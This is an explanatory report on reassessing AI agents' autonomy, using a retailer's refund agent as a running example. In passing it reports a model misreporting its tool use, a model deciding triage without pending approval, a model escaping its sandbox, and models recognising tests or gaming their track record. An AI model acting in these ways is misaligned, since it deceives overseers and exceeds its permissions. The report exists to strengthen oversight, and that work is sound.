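On balance, a plan is safer than deciding each increase when someone asks for it, as long as the retailer treats failure as a normal outcome. To do that, it can set an earliest date for each step but no target date, and leave the savings out of the budget until the agent has passed. It should be willing to stay at step 1 permanently. If the retailer has already promised the clerk's desk to someone else, it is unlikely to keep her there even if the agent fails the entry test.

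Some increases should not be approved in advance, even with these precautions. The refund agent's plan is reasonable because the retailer can cap its losses and bring the clerk back the same day. But an agent with permission to delete customer databases could do irreversible damage before any stopping rule took effect. For that agent, the company should follow the FDA's approach to intended use and require a new assessment before it lets deletions go ahead without a person's approval.

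## What should the new assessment test, and how much evidence is enough?

A new assessment doesn't have to repeat all of the old one. If the retailer's clerk stops approving refunds, the retailer must find out what else catches the agent's mistakes, but it probably learns nothing by retesting whether the agent can read an order number. To limit the work safely, the retailer has to know which claims in its safety case depend on the approval, permission or time limit it is changing.

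### Tracing the claims that depend on a change

In the original arrangement, the clerk approves every refund, the limit is €100 and the agent runs during office hours. The table shows three changes to that arrangement separately. When the agent runs overnight, nobody is there to approve refunds.

| Claim in the safety case | Approval removed | Limit raised to €1,000 | Agent runs overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
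| The agent matches each complaint to the right order | Keep | Keep | Check the order data at night |
| At least 90% of wrong refunds fail before payment | Retest | Retest on large refunds | Retest |
| The retailer can absorb the worst day's loss | Recalculate | Recalculate | Recalculate |
| Someone can stop the agent within 10 minutes | Retest | Keep | Retest at night |
| Refunds go only to the original card | Keep | Keep | Keep |

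If the order system updates its records at midnight, an agent matching complaints to orders overnight may read incomplete records. This risk, in the top right cell, is easy to miss because the task seems unrelated to working hours. The retailer is more likely to notice the risk if it recorded the conditions in which it collected each piece of evidence.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes a way to keep such records. Engineers label each piece of evidence with its version and a list of the inputs that produced it. When an input changes, software can flag every result that relied on the old version, directly or indirectly. The method was only a proposal, and its inputs were mainly engineering documents. For an agent, the list should also include the approver, the spending limit and the hours of operation.

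Later tools automate more of the work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software that finds the branch of a safety argument affected by an update and reruns only the necessary checks. But according to *ACCESS* (2024), engineers still trace the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence supports which claim. A company without such a record should retest more, because it can't justify skipping any checks.

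Some changes affect too many claims for partial testing to be enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends targeted tests for minor changes but says that changes to physical authority or exposure to hazards may require evaluating the system again.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that engineers keep updating while the system is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to frontier AI. They proposed linking safety claims to live measurements and partly automating the revision of the safety case, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

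Lee and colleagues add a template for systems that keep changing. After an update, the developer has to argue again that the system is acceptably safe. The argument has to show that the developer followed its change procedure, that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that the safety indicators remain within limits set beforehand.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a way to calculate how much confidence each claim deserves as new measurements arrive. Herd and Heinemann tested it on simulated detection of traffic cones at roadworks. Confidence grows gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold and drops at once when the indicator goes outside it. This suits the retailer, which should react faster to a failed monthly test than to another month without problems.

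But a live indicator can mislead when autonomy increases. Suppose the retailer tracks how many proposals the clerk rejects. Once she stops reviewing them, the count falls to zero and the agent looks perfect on the dashboard. Before making the change, the retailer therefore has to check that each indicator will still measure something afterward.

### The order of the evidence

The retailer should begin with tests in which mistakes cost nothing, and let the agent move real money only after it passes them.

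The new assessment can start by replaying past complaints through the new arrangement. Before releasing a model, OpenAI similarly takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The typical forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report one much larger error. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and did so 21 times as often as they had forecast.

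Replay is good at estimating common errors on familiar cases. OpenAI's version can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages, and it simulates only one reply at a time. Tools make replay harder, because the agent needs realistic responses from systems that have changed since the original cases. At the retailer, replay can't show how customers will behave once they learn that nobody checks their claims.

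Next, the agent can handle today's complaints without being able to pay refunds. The clerk still decides, while the retailer records what the agent and the automated check would have done. Unlike a replay, this includes current products and frauds and the real order system. However, agreement with the clerk doesn't prove that a decision was right. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people scoring bids for contracts. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, pairs with an AI reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and all-human pairs 3.0%. These results suggest similar consistency, but both kinds of pair could have been consistently wrong, so the retailer still needs to have a sample of refunds checked independently.

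Testing an agent without letting it act also doesn't show how it would handle the consequences of its actions. If the agent would have paid a customer but the clerk refused, nobody sees how the agent would have responded to what the customer wrote after being paid.

To assess overnight running, the retailer needs tests that last the full 14 hours, in a copy of its systems that includes the midnight update. Full-length runs can reveal a growing backlog of complaints, as well as the kind of long-task failure that OpenAI's tests missed. They are slow, so the retailer will have only a few of them.

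Attack testing looks for failures that ordinary customers wouldn't cause. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing with realistic tool permissions, partial failures, deceptive documents and attacks with several steps. Testers should also put the agent under pressure. In one scenario from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a hospital assistant faces a growing queue while a clinician's approval is pending. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, made the final triage decision itself. The retailer could test its agent with a queue of 500 customers and a note that a manager will approve their refunds shortly.

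A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the result covers only the attacks the testers tried. The result also doesn't give a useful failure rate, because fraudsters reuse the attacks that work.

After these tests, the retailer can let the agent pay a small share of real refunds on its own. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only in real use. A limited release can reveal these failures while exposing few customers to them. But if 5% of customers take part, the agent handles only 10 refunds a day, and fraudsters may not target such a small trial. A month without failures is therefore weak evidence that a full release would be safe.

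Before widening the release, the retailer should rehearse returning the agent to its old setting. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested whether withdrawing an agent's authority stops it. In 112 scripted operations, the agent's authorisation had expired, changed or become unavailable for checking. A static check blocked none of these operations, while a live check, which reconfirmed the authorisation before each sensitive operation, blocked all 112. The live check still let the agent recover from errors in all 16 cases where the agent's authorisation remained valid.

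Those tests were local and scripted, so the retailer must try this on its own payment system. It could withdraw the agent's permission while refunds are in progress and count any payments that still go out. It should also measure how long the clerk takes to resume approving refunds. A rehearsal on a quiet day may make the return to manual approval look easier than it would be during a fraud, but it can reveal that the stop button doesn't work.

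### How many clean runs?

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing in every session. The chance that *n* independent sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the "rule of three", which drug researchers use when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the drug could still cause it. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

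To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a company therefore needs about 3,000 clean sessions, and more if failures occur. The table gives rounded results from the general formula in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
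| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The retailer has to set the number of sessions and how many failures it will permit before testing starts, as with the entry tests in its change plan. Otherwise, the 95% figure no longer holds.

The original safety case accepted 0.6 wrong payments among 200 refunds a day, or 0.3%. To show that the new arrangement is no worse, the retailer needs 1,000 refunds without an error, which takes five days. But an arrangement with a true error rate of 0.1%, a third of the accepted rate, has only a 37% chance of passing this test. If the test covers 2,100 refunds and permits two errors, the chance of passing rises to about 65%, and the test takes just over ten days.

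The automated check needs its own test with planted wrong refunds, because few occur in ordinary work. If it catches 18 of 20, its score is 90%, but its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 90%, the retailer needs 29 planted refunds with no misses, or 61 with two. It should plant at least that many in each refund size range it wants to approve.

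A finding of zero errors is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the retailer's auditors notice only half of wrong refunds, the retailer needs to audit twice as many refunds, with no errors found, to support the same claim.

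What counts as one trial depends on the failure. For a wrong refund, each complaint can count as one trial. For a fault that builds up during the night, such as a forgotten instruction, the whole night is one trial. Showing that fewer than one night in 1,000 goes wrong would take 3,000 nights without a failure, or more than eight years. Twenty test copies could provide them in five months, if the copies were independent.

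### Why severe harms need limits on damage

Kalra and Paddock worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

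The same arithmetic applies to any rare disaster. To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in ten years, the retailer would need about 30 years of testing without one, and it would almost certainly change the agent during that time.

The retailer can instead limit what a failure costs. Under the planned cap, the agent can't pay out more than €2,000 a night, whether it misreads a complaint, falls for a fraud or fails in a way nobody imagined. Testing the cap takes much less time than testing the agent, because the cap is ordinary software with a fixed rule. Testers can try to exceed it with one large refund, many small ones and several simultaneous requests. The payment system has to enforce the cap, and the agent must have no permission to change it.

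The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when its software ran without such a limit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts how a faulty update sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. A working cap on the total value of orders could have contained the loss even if no one had predicted the fault.

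Financial losses are unusually easy to cap. A company can't undo the leak of a medical record, and may not be able to restore a deleted database. To guard against such harms, it can withhold the relevant permission, keep backups the agent can't reach, or require approval for that action. If none of these is practical, 3,000 clean sessions aren't enough to justify removing the approver.

### When the assumptions fail

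The rule of three assumes independent trials, stable conditions and the same system throughout. Lee and colleagues warn that statistical safety arguments are sensitive to the first two assumptions, and all three often fail to hold for agents.

Suppose the retailer tests 300 complaints, each in ten slightly different wordings, for 3,000 tests in total. If the agent always treats the ten versions of a complaint alike, the retailer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Adding more rewordings won't lower the bound, so the sample needs to vary the product, customer, language and reason for complaint.

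Conditions also change. A test run in March includes few Christmas returns, and fraudsters adapt once they learn how the agent works. The retailer can test separately for conditions it expects, but it can't sample next year's frauds. When it reports its conclusion, it should therefore state the period and the kinds of complaint that the test covered.

The model may also change during the test. Lee and colleagues point out that companies can't control when vendors update the models they use. If the retailer gets 1,500 clean refunds with one version and 1,500 with the next, it can't assume that all 3,000 count as evidence about the new version. The new version's 1,500 refunds alone support a bound of only 1 in 500.

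Agents that save notes and skills can change without an update from the vendor. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes checking, whenever an agent saves or reuses something, whether its authority or scope has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that a stricter rule, which voids the evidence after any change, detects every change but also rejects many harmless ones. During a short test, the retailer can keep the model version fixed and switch off saved notes, as it does under its change plan.

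### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

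A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and it may not behave differently in either case. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

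The same paper cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models, only five of which complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't invalidate every result, but a company can't assume that its own model is unaffected.

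An agent is less likely to recognise a test if the cases are realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of traditional test cases. The retailer should therefore plant wrong refunds among the day's ordinary work, adapted from real complaints and given plausible names and order numbers. It can then compare the agent's error rate on planted cases with its rate on similar real ones that auditors have investigated. If the agent does much better on the planted cases, the retailer shouldn't rely on them.

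A difference in instructions between tests and use is simpler and may matter more for this agent. If its instructions say a clerk reviews every refund, the retailer will have to delete that sentence when the reviews stop. Deleting it may make the model either more careful or less careful. The tests should therefore use the exact instructions the agent will have when it works alone.

### Who signs off, and what an outsider can check

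The customer service team should write the new safety case because it knows the work best. But it also wants faster refunds, so the head of risk should make the decision, after a reviewer from neither team has tried to find fault with the argument. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the reviewer should come from outside the company. The manager on call should confirm that she can do the job the plan gives her.

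*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes what such a reviewer needs. Six people spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They praised how explicit the argument was, but they couldn't tell whether it covered only the model or also its tools and memory, which staff would use it, what oversight applied, or whether the company had relied on the argument when it released the model. They also wanted a justification for how long the conclusions would remain valid. An increase in autonomy changes a model's tools and oversight, so a reviewer can't judge the increase without knowing what those are.

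The sign-off should approve a specific arrangement, such as refunds up to €100 in office hours with a named model version until 30 June. The record behind it should contain:

- the old and new settings, including instructions, tools, hours and staffing
- every claim in the safety case, marked as retested or carried over, with the reason
- the sample sizes and pass marks, and the date on which the retailer set them
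- all test results, including failed and abandoned runs
- how auditors looked for errors, and how many planted ones they found
- the limits on damage and the result of the rehearsed return
- the reviewer's objections, the replies and the name of the person who decided.

An outsider also needs access to some of the company's cases, because the company can choose flattering examples. OpenAI tested whether outsiders could forecast its models' behaviour from public conversations instead of its private logs. The average forecast from public conversations was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Few companies have even public data like this to use in place of their logs, so the retailer should let the outsider draw a random sample from its logs, with customers' personal details removed.

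Finally, the retailer should write down what it expects. Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, and disclosed that they had updated their method after the model's release. The retailer could record a forecast of at most two wrong payments per 1,000 refunds, then add the audited figure beside it three months later.

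## Should autonomy be reassessed at fixed triggers or earned continuously?

Six months after the retailer signs off on its new arrangement, the refund agent has made few mistakes, and the head of customer service wants to raise its limit. Some proposals for governing agents would require a new assessment at that point, however good the agent's record. Others would let the record justify the increase.

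A fixed trigger creates a duty to reassess that is hard to argue away. If any limit above €100 needs a new assessment, staff don't have to agree on whether €130 is risky. Outsiders can enforce such a rule too. California's regulators, for example, don't have to judge a robotaxi company's software to find out whether the company has extended its hours. A trigger also forces somebody to decide before the change, while refusing is still easy. If the limit instead rose by €1 a day for as long as the agent did well, it would reach €500 without anyone approving that figure.

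The case for earned autonomy is that it relies on how an agent has behaved with real customers, while an assessment only predicts how it will behave. Good monitoring can also catch changes that nobody listed as triggers, such as a clerk who has stopped reading, and it can work faster. If wrong payments double one morning, software can start requiring the clerk's approval again that afternoon. People may also accept the reversal more easily, because they expect earned autonomy to go down as well as up.

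### Who proposes what

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which come close to reassessment at fixed triggers. A developer would give an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, a working agent and an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. If the developer changed the agent or its environment, it would have to renew the certificate, although a minor update could get a quicker review.

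Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level by running it on tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much supervision would make it safe. A refund agent that settled enough complaints without help would count as level 5, even if some of its failures were payments to fraudsters.

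Earned autonomy has support from a broad group of experts. A consensus report from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries, came with ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, a company can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The principles don't cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, and a good record would be most misleading for those agents.

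Singapore's own guidance is more cautious. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital regulator, advises companies to introduce agents gradually, for example by starting with experienced users or lower-risk systems. It calls for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for regular audits of whether that approval works. The January version doesn't say that companies should relax those approvals for an agent with a good record. It warns that people are more likely to over-trust a system that has been reliable, so supervisors may become less watchful just as the agent is earning more autonomy. IMDA updated the framework in May with case studies on problems such as automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

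The most detailed plan for earning autonomy is *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance. An agent starts as an "Intern", which can only read data and report, and can rise through three more levels.

| Promotion to | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior: recommends, and a person approves | 2 weeks | No minimum | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit |
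| Senior: acts, then notifies people | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus penetration testing |
| Principal: acts alone within its domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus adversarial testing |

Besides the agent's record, promotion requires evidence of business value, no critical incidents and the approval of named managers. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. The framework lists refunds within limits as suitable work for a Senior agent. An agent could therefore start paying refunds on its own without adversarial testing, although dishonest customers are one of the main threats it faces.

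The Alliance's chief executive, Reavis (2026), proposes a second scale in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* as a draft for discussion. Its levels run from 0 to 5, with stricter sign-off and more frequent reviews at higher levels. A business owner might approve a level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a level 4 agent might need an executive's approval and a weekly review. Reavis asks whether an agent should drop automatically from level 3 to level 1 when monitoring detects an anomaly. He also insists that software enforce the limits, because a policy means little if the agent still has the access it forbids.

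There is little evidence so far that staged promotion makes agents safer. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team whose agent had more than 95% of its recommendations approved unchanged, but gives no results for the agent acting without approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) illustrates a similar progression with a customer-service email agent, but states that the example is not an empirical evaluation.

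### Should some autonomy be out of reach?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a third position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They call a system fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. The paper reviews research, product marketing and news reports against 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. It finds that more autonomy could make agents more helpful and efficient, but also increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. It finds no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy.

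Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the ability to say no in such cases. They favour semi-autonomous systems, so they don't object to every agent that acts without approval. The refund agent is below full autonomy on their scale, even without its clerk, because it can only choose among functions its developers wrote.

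A coding agent is harder to classify because it writes and runs new code, but often inside a sandbox. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on how well the sandbox contains it. OpenAI's long-running model got past its sandbox after about an hour, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern that an agent able to write code may not stay within its limits.

Their review can identify kinds of risk but can't measure how large they are. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their highest autonomy level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see exceptions for closed environments where the agent can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Anthropic's planted-command experiment suggests that people can be a poor safeguard even on simpler work. This is a reason to replace routine approvals with a better check, but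 a company can do that and still keep a person able to stop the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues usefully add that some permissions can be withheld regardless of a new assessment or a good record. For example, the retailer could permanently bar its agent from changing its own payment cap, however many refunds it handles correctly.

### A record that depends on the clerk

Suppose the retailer uses the Cloud Security Alliance's levels and measures accuracy as the share of the agent's proposals that the clerk accepts. In the original example, if she approves every correct refund, she rejects 5.4 of the agent's 200 proposals a day and accepts 97.3%. The agent passes the 95% mark, although wrong payments would rise tenfold if she stopped reviewing its proposals.

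If a supervisor stops reading and approves everything, the acceptance rate rises to 100%, so the agent's record looks better when the supervisor is less attentive. Claude Code would also pass if judged by its users' approvals, even though Anthropic's testers let most of the planted commands through.

Supporters of earned autonomy can reasonably reply that accuracy should be measured independently, through audits and planted errors. The retailer can also base the pass mark on the loss it will accept rather than on a general figure such as 95%. Both steps make promotion slower, more expensive and much closer to a safety assessment.

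### From €50 to €5,000

Suppose the agent has paid 3,000 refunds of up to €50 and a reliable audit has found no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate on such refunds is probably below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, errors in 200 refunds a day would cost the retailer at most €10 a day on average. If the same rate applied to refunds of €5,000, that maximum would be €1,000 a day.

The agent's error rate on small refunds probably wouldn't apply to large ones. A €50 refund might be for a broken lamp, while a €5,000 refund might be for a kitchen that arrived with parts missing, where the agent has to read a contract and decide who is at fault. Larger payments also attract more fraud. If the agent has handled only 12 refunds that large, getting all of them right is still compatible with an error rate of up to 22%.

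The retailer could keep a separate record for each size of refund and each kind of decision, so that good work on lamp refunds wouldn't earn the agent autonomy over kitchen refunds. That works for common tasks, but an agent that gets 12 very large claims a year would need 250 years to handle 3,000 of them. For those claims, the retailer would have to use planted cases and a cap on losses, or keep a person approving the refunds. Earned autonomy works best where mistakes happen often enough to measure and cause losses small enough to accept.

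### New models and good behaviour

A new model also interrupts the agent's track record, because the earlier results came from a different system. If the vendor replaced the model every two months and the retailer restarted the agent as an Intern each time, the agent would reach Senior after six weeks, stay there for about three, and start again. It would never reach Principal, which takes at least 14 weeks.

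Starting from zero with each new model would waste some good evidence. The payment cap and the staff's response times don't depend on the model, and the retailer can replay old complaints through the new model before installing it. If it does well, it could take over most of the old model's tasks within days. But the retailer would then be relying on a test triggered by the change of model, much as Feng and colleagues propose.

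A harder problem is an agent that behaves differently while its record is at stake, which it could do without any plan to deceive. An agent that can send difficult complaints to the clerk may send her many during its trial, so that nearly all the complaints it decides itself are easy. If the retailer then limits referrals, the agent has to decide cases that its record doesn't cover.

A more capable agent might recognise that its behaviour is being assessed and behave well until it has more freedom. Current models can often tell tests from real use. Feng and colleagues raise the related possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions. There is no evidence that a refund agent would do either. Both risks matter more for agents that could do severe damage, because they might cause it with a single action.

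The retailer can keep auditing refunds at random after each promotion of the agent and compare its error rate before and after. It shouldn't tell the agent which refunds it will audit. These measures would reveal a change in everyday behaviour, but they wouldn't undo a single catastrophic action, so the permissions that make such an action possible shouldn't depend on the agent's track record.

People can distort a record too. A manager who wants the agent promoted may log a serious mistake as a minor one, especially if a critical incident would restart the agent's qualifying period. Someone outside her team should therefore classify the incidents.

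### Do fixed triggers hold up better?

Fixed triggers also work poorly when updates are frequent. If the vendor changes the model every month and each assessment takes two weeks, the retailer spends half the year assessing. It may fall behind on security fixes, or start describing new versions as minor to avoid reassessment. A predetermined change plan can shorten the wait for changes that the retailer can foresee. For other updates, the retailer can retest only the safety claims affected.

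The assessments can also become a formality. An assessor who sees 12 similar applications a year and has never refused one is in much the same position as the refund clerk, and may start approving them unread. Requiring more assessments would make this worse. The retailer could instead require them only for changes that matter, and sometimes give the assessor an application with a planted flaw. If she misses it, the retailer learns that its outside check is weak, which it could not tell from signed forms alone.

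Managers can also keep each change just below a threshold. The change ledger limits this by adding up small increases, but only for the quantities it tracks. If those are the limit, the hourly cap and the hours, a manager could let the agent waive return shipping costs or issue gift vouchers, and argue that neither is a refund. A broad trigger for any new kind of action would help, although someone would still have to decide what counts as new. That is a smaller problem than having no trigger, because the manager would have to convince someone else that the action isn't new.

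Fixed triggers are weakest when no one proposes a change, as when the clerk stops reading. A trigger based on measured behaviour can cover such cases, but it requires the continuous monitoring that supporters of earned autonomy want. In practice, each approach ends up using parts of the other.

A sensible way to combine them is to require less evidence for reducing autonomy than for increasing it. If a monitor wrongly sends refunds back to the clerk for an afternoon, customers wait a few hours, but if a misleading record leads the retailer to raise the limit to €5,000, the retailer may lose money. A few bad results can therefore justify reducing autonomy, even though the same number of good results wouldn't justify increasing it.

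### How two-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation has combined fixed approvals with a continuing record for four decades. A two-engine airliner can fly on one engine if the other fails, but it needs to reach an airport in case the second fails too. From 1953, American rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their one-engine speed. Airlines therefore had to fly them on longer routes across oceans or use aircraft with three or four engines.

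Jet engines became much more reliable, and in 1985 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, set out how an airline could get approval for up to 120 minutes. In 1988 it added 180 minutes. The FAA looked at how often engines of the same type had shut down in flight across the world's airlines. An airline also normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before using the 120-minute limit, and another year under that limit before moving to 180.

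Rules from 2007 opened longer limits more generally and set these rates:

| Maximum distance from an airport | Shutdowns allowed across the world fleet, per 1,000 engine-hours | Rate at which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

After approval, airlines must keep monitoring their average shutdown rate over the past 12 months. If it rises above the figure in the last column, they must look for common causes and systematic errors.

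The standard gets stricter as the distance grows. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion. At 0.02, its chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, so the longer diversion is safer on this measure. By the same reasoning, an agent whose refund limit rises from €50 to €5,000 should make a hundredth as many mistakes per refund to keep the retailer's maximum expected loss the same.

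Regulators later allowed some aircraft to skip the early steps. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes when it entered service. Boeing had designed it for long flights over water and had flown one test aircraft through 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. European regulators started the same aircraft at 120 minutes and required a year of experience before 180. The 777 went on to have a very good record, so the FAA's decision worked out well. In 2014 European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes before its first passenger flight.

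Testing doesn't find everything, though. The Boeing 787 also had approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 2011. Boeing had estimated that the plane's batteries would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within about 52,000 hours, and in January 2013 regulators grounded the fleet.

Regulators can also shorten a limit. In 2018 the FAA cut the maximum for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140 after cracks appeared in compressor blades. No aircraft had lost both engines, but if one failed, the other would have to run at high power for a long time, which could make its blades fail too.

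### Where engines and agents differ

The scheme for airliners works partly because engine shutdowns are obvious and usually harmless, so airlines can count hundreds of them and estimate the chance of a disaster that has almost never happened. By contrast, a wrong refund may go unnoticed, and an agent's first serious failure may itself be a disaster. The retailer can get a similar early warning by counting the wrong payments that its automated check stops, but it still needs audits to find the ones that get through.

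Engines of one type also do nearly the same job everywhere, so regulators can pool millions of operating hours from many airlines. Two retailers that use the same AI model may give it different instructions and tools and serve different kinds of customers, so a low error rate at one is weak evidence about the other. Airlines keep an engine type in service for decades and must follow an approved standard for its configuration and maintenance. An AI vendor may replace a model before it has a useful record.

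The second engine provides protection that many agents lack, but one cause can stop both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost all its fuel through a leak, and both engines stopped. It glided to the Azores, where everyone survived. To reduce the risk of shared mistakes, American rules generally stop the same mechanic from doing the same critical work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If the retailer's agent and its automated check use the same model, one misleading complaint might lead both to make the same mistake. A check built on a different model would be less likely to repeat it, and a fixed payment cap wouldn't depend on either model.

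Unlike an engine, an agent may also behave better during an inspection, and people may profit from making it fail. The refund agent's customers learn from each other, so its past error rate can become outdated as soon as one of them discovers a trick that works.
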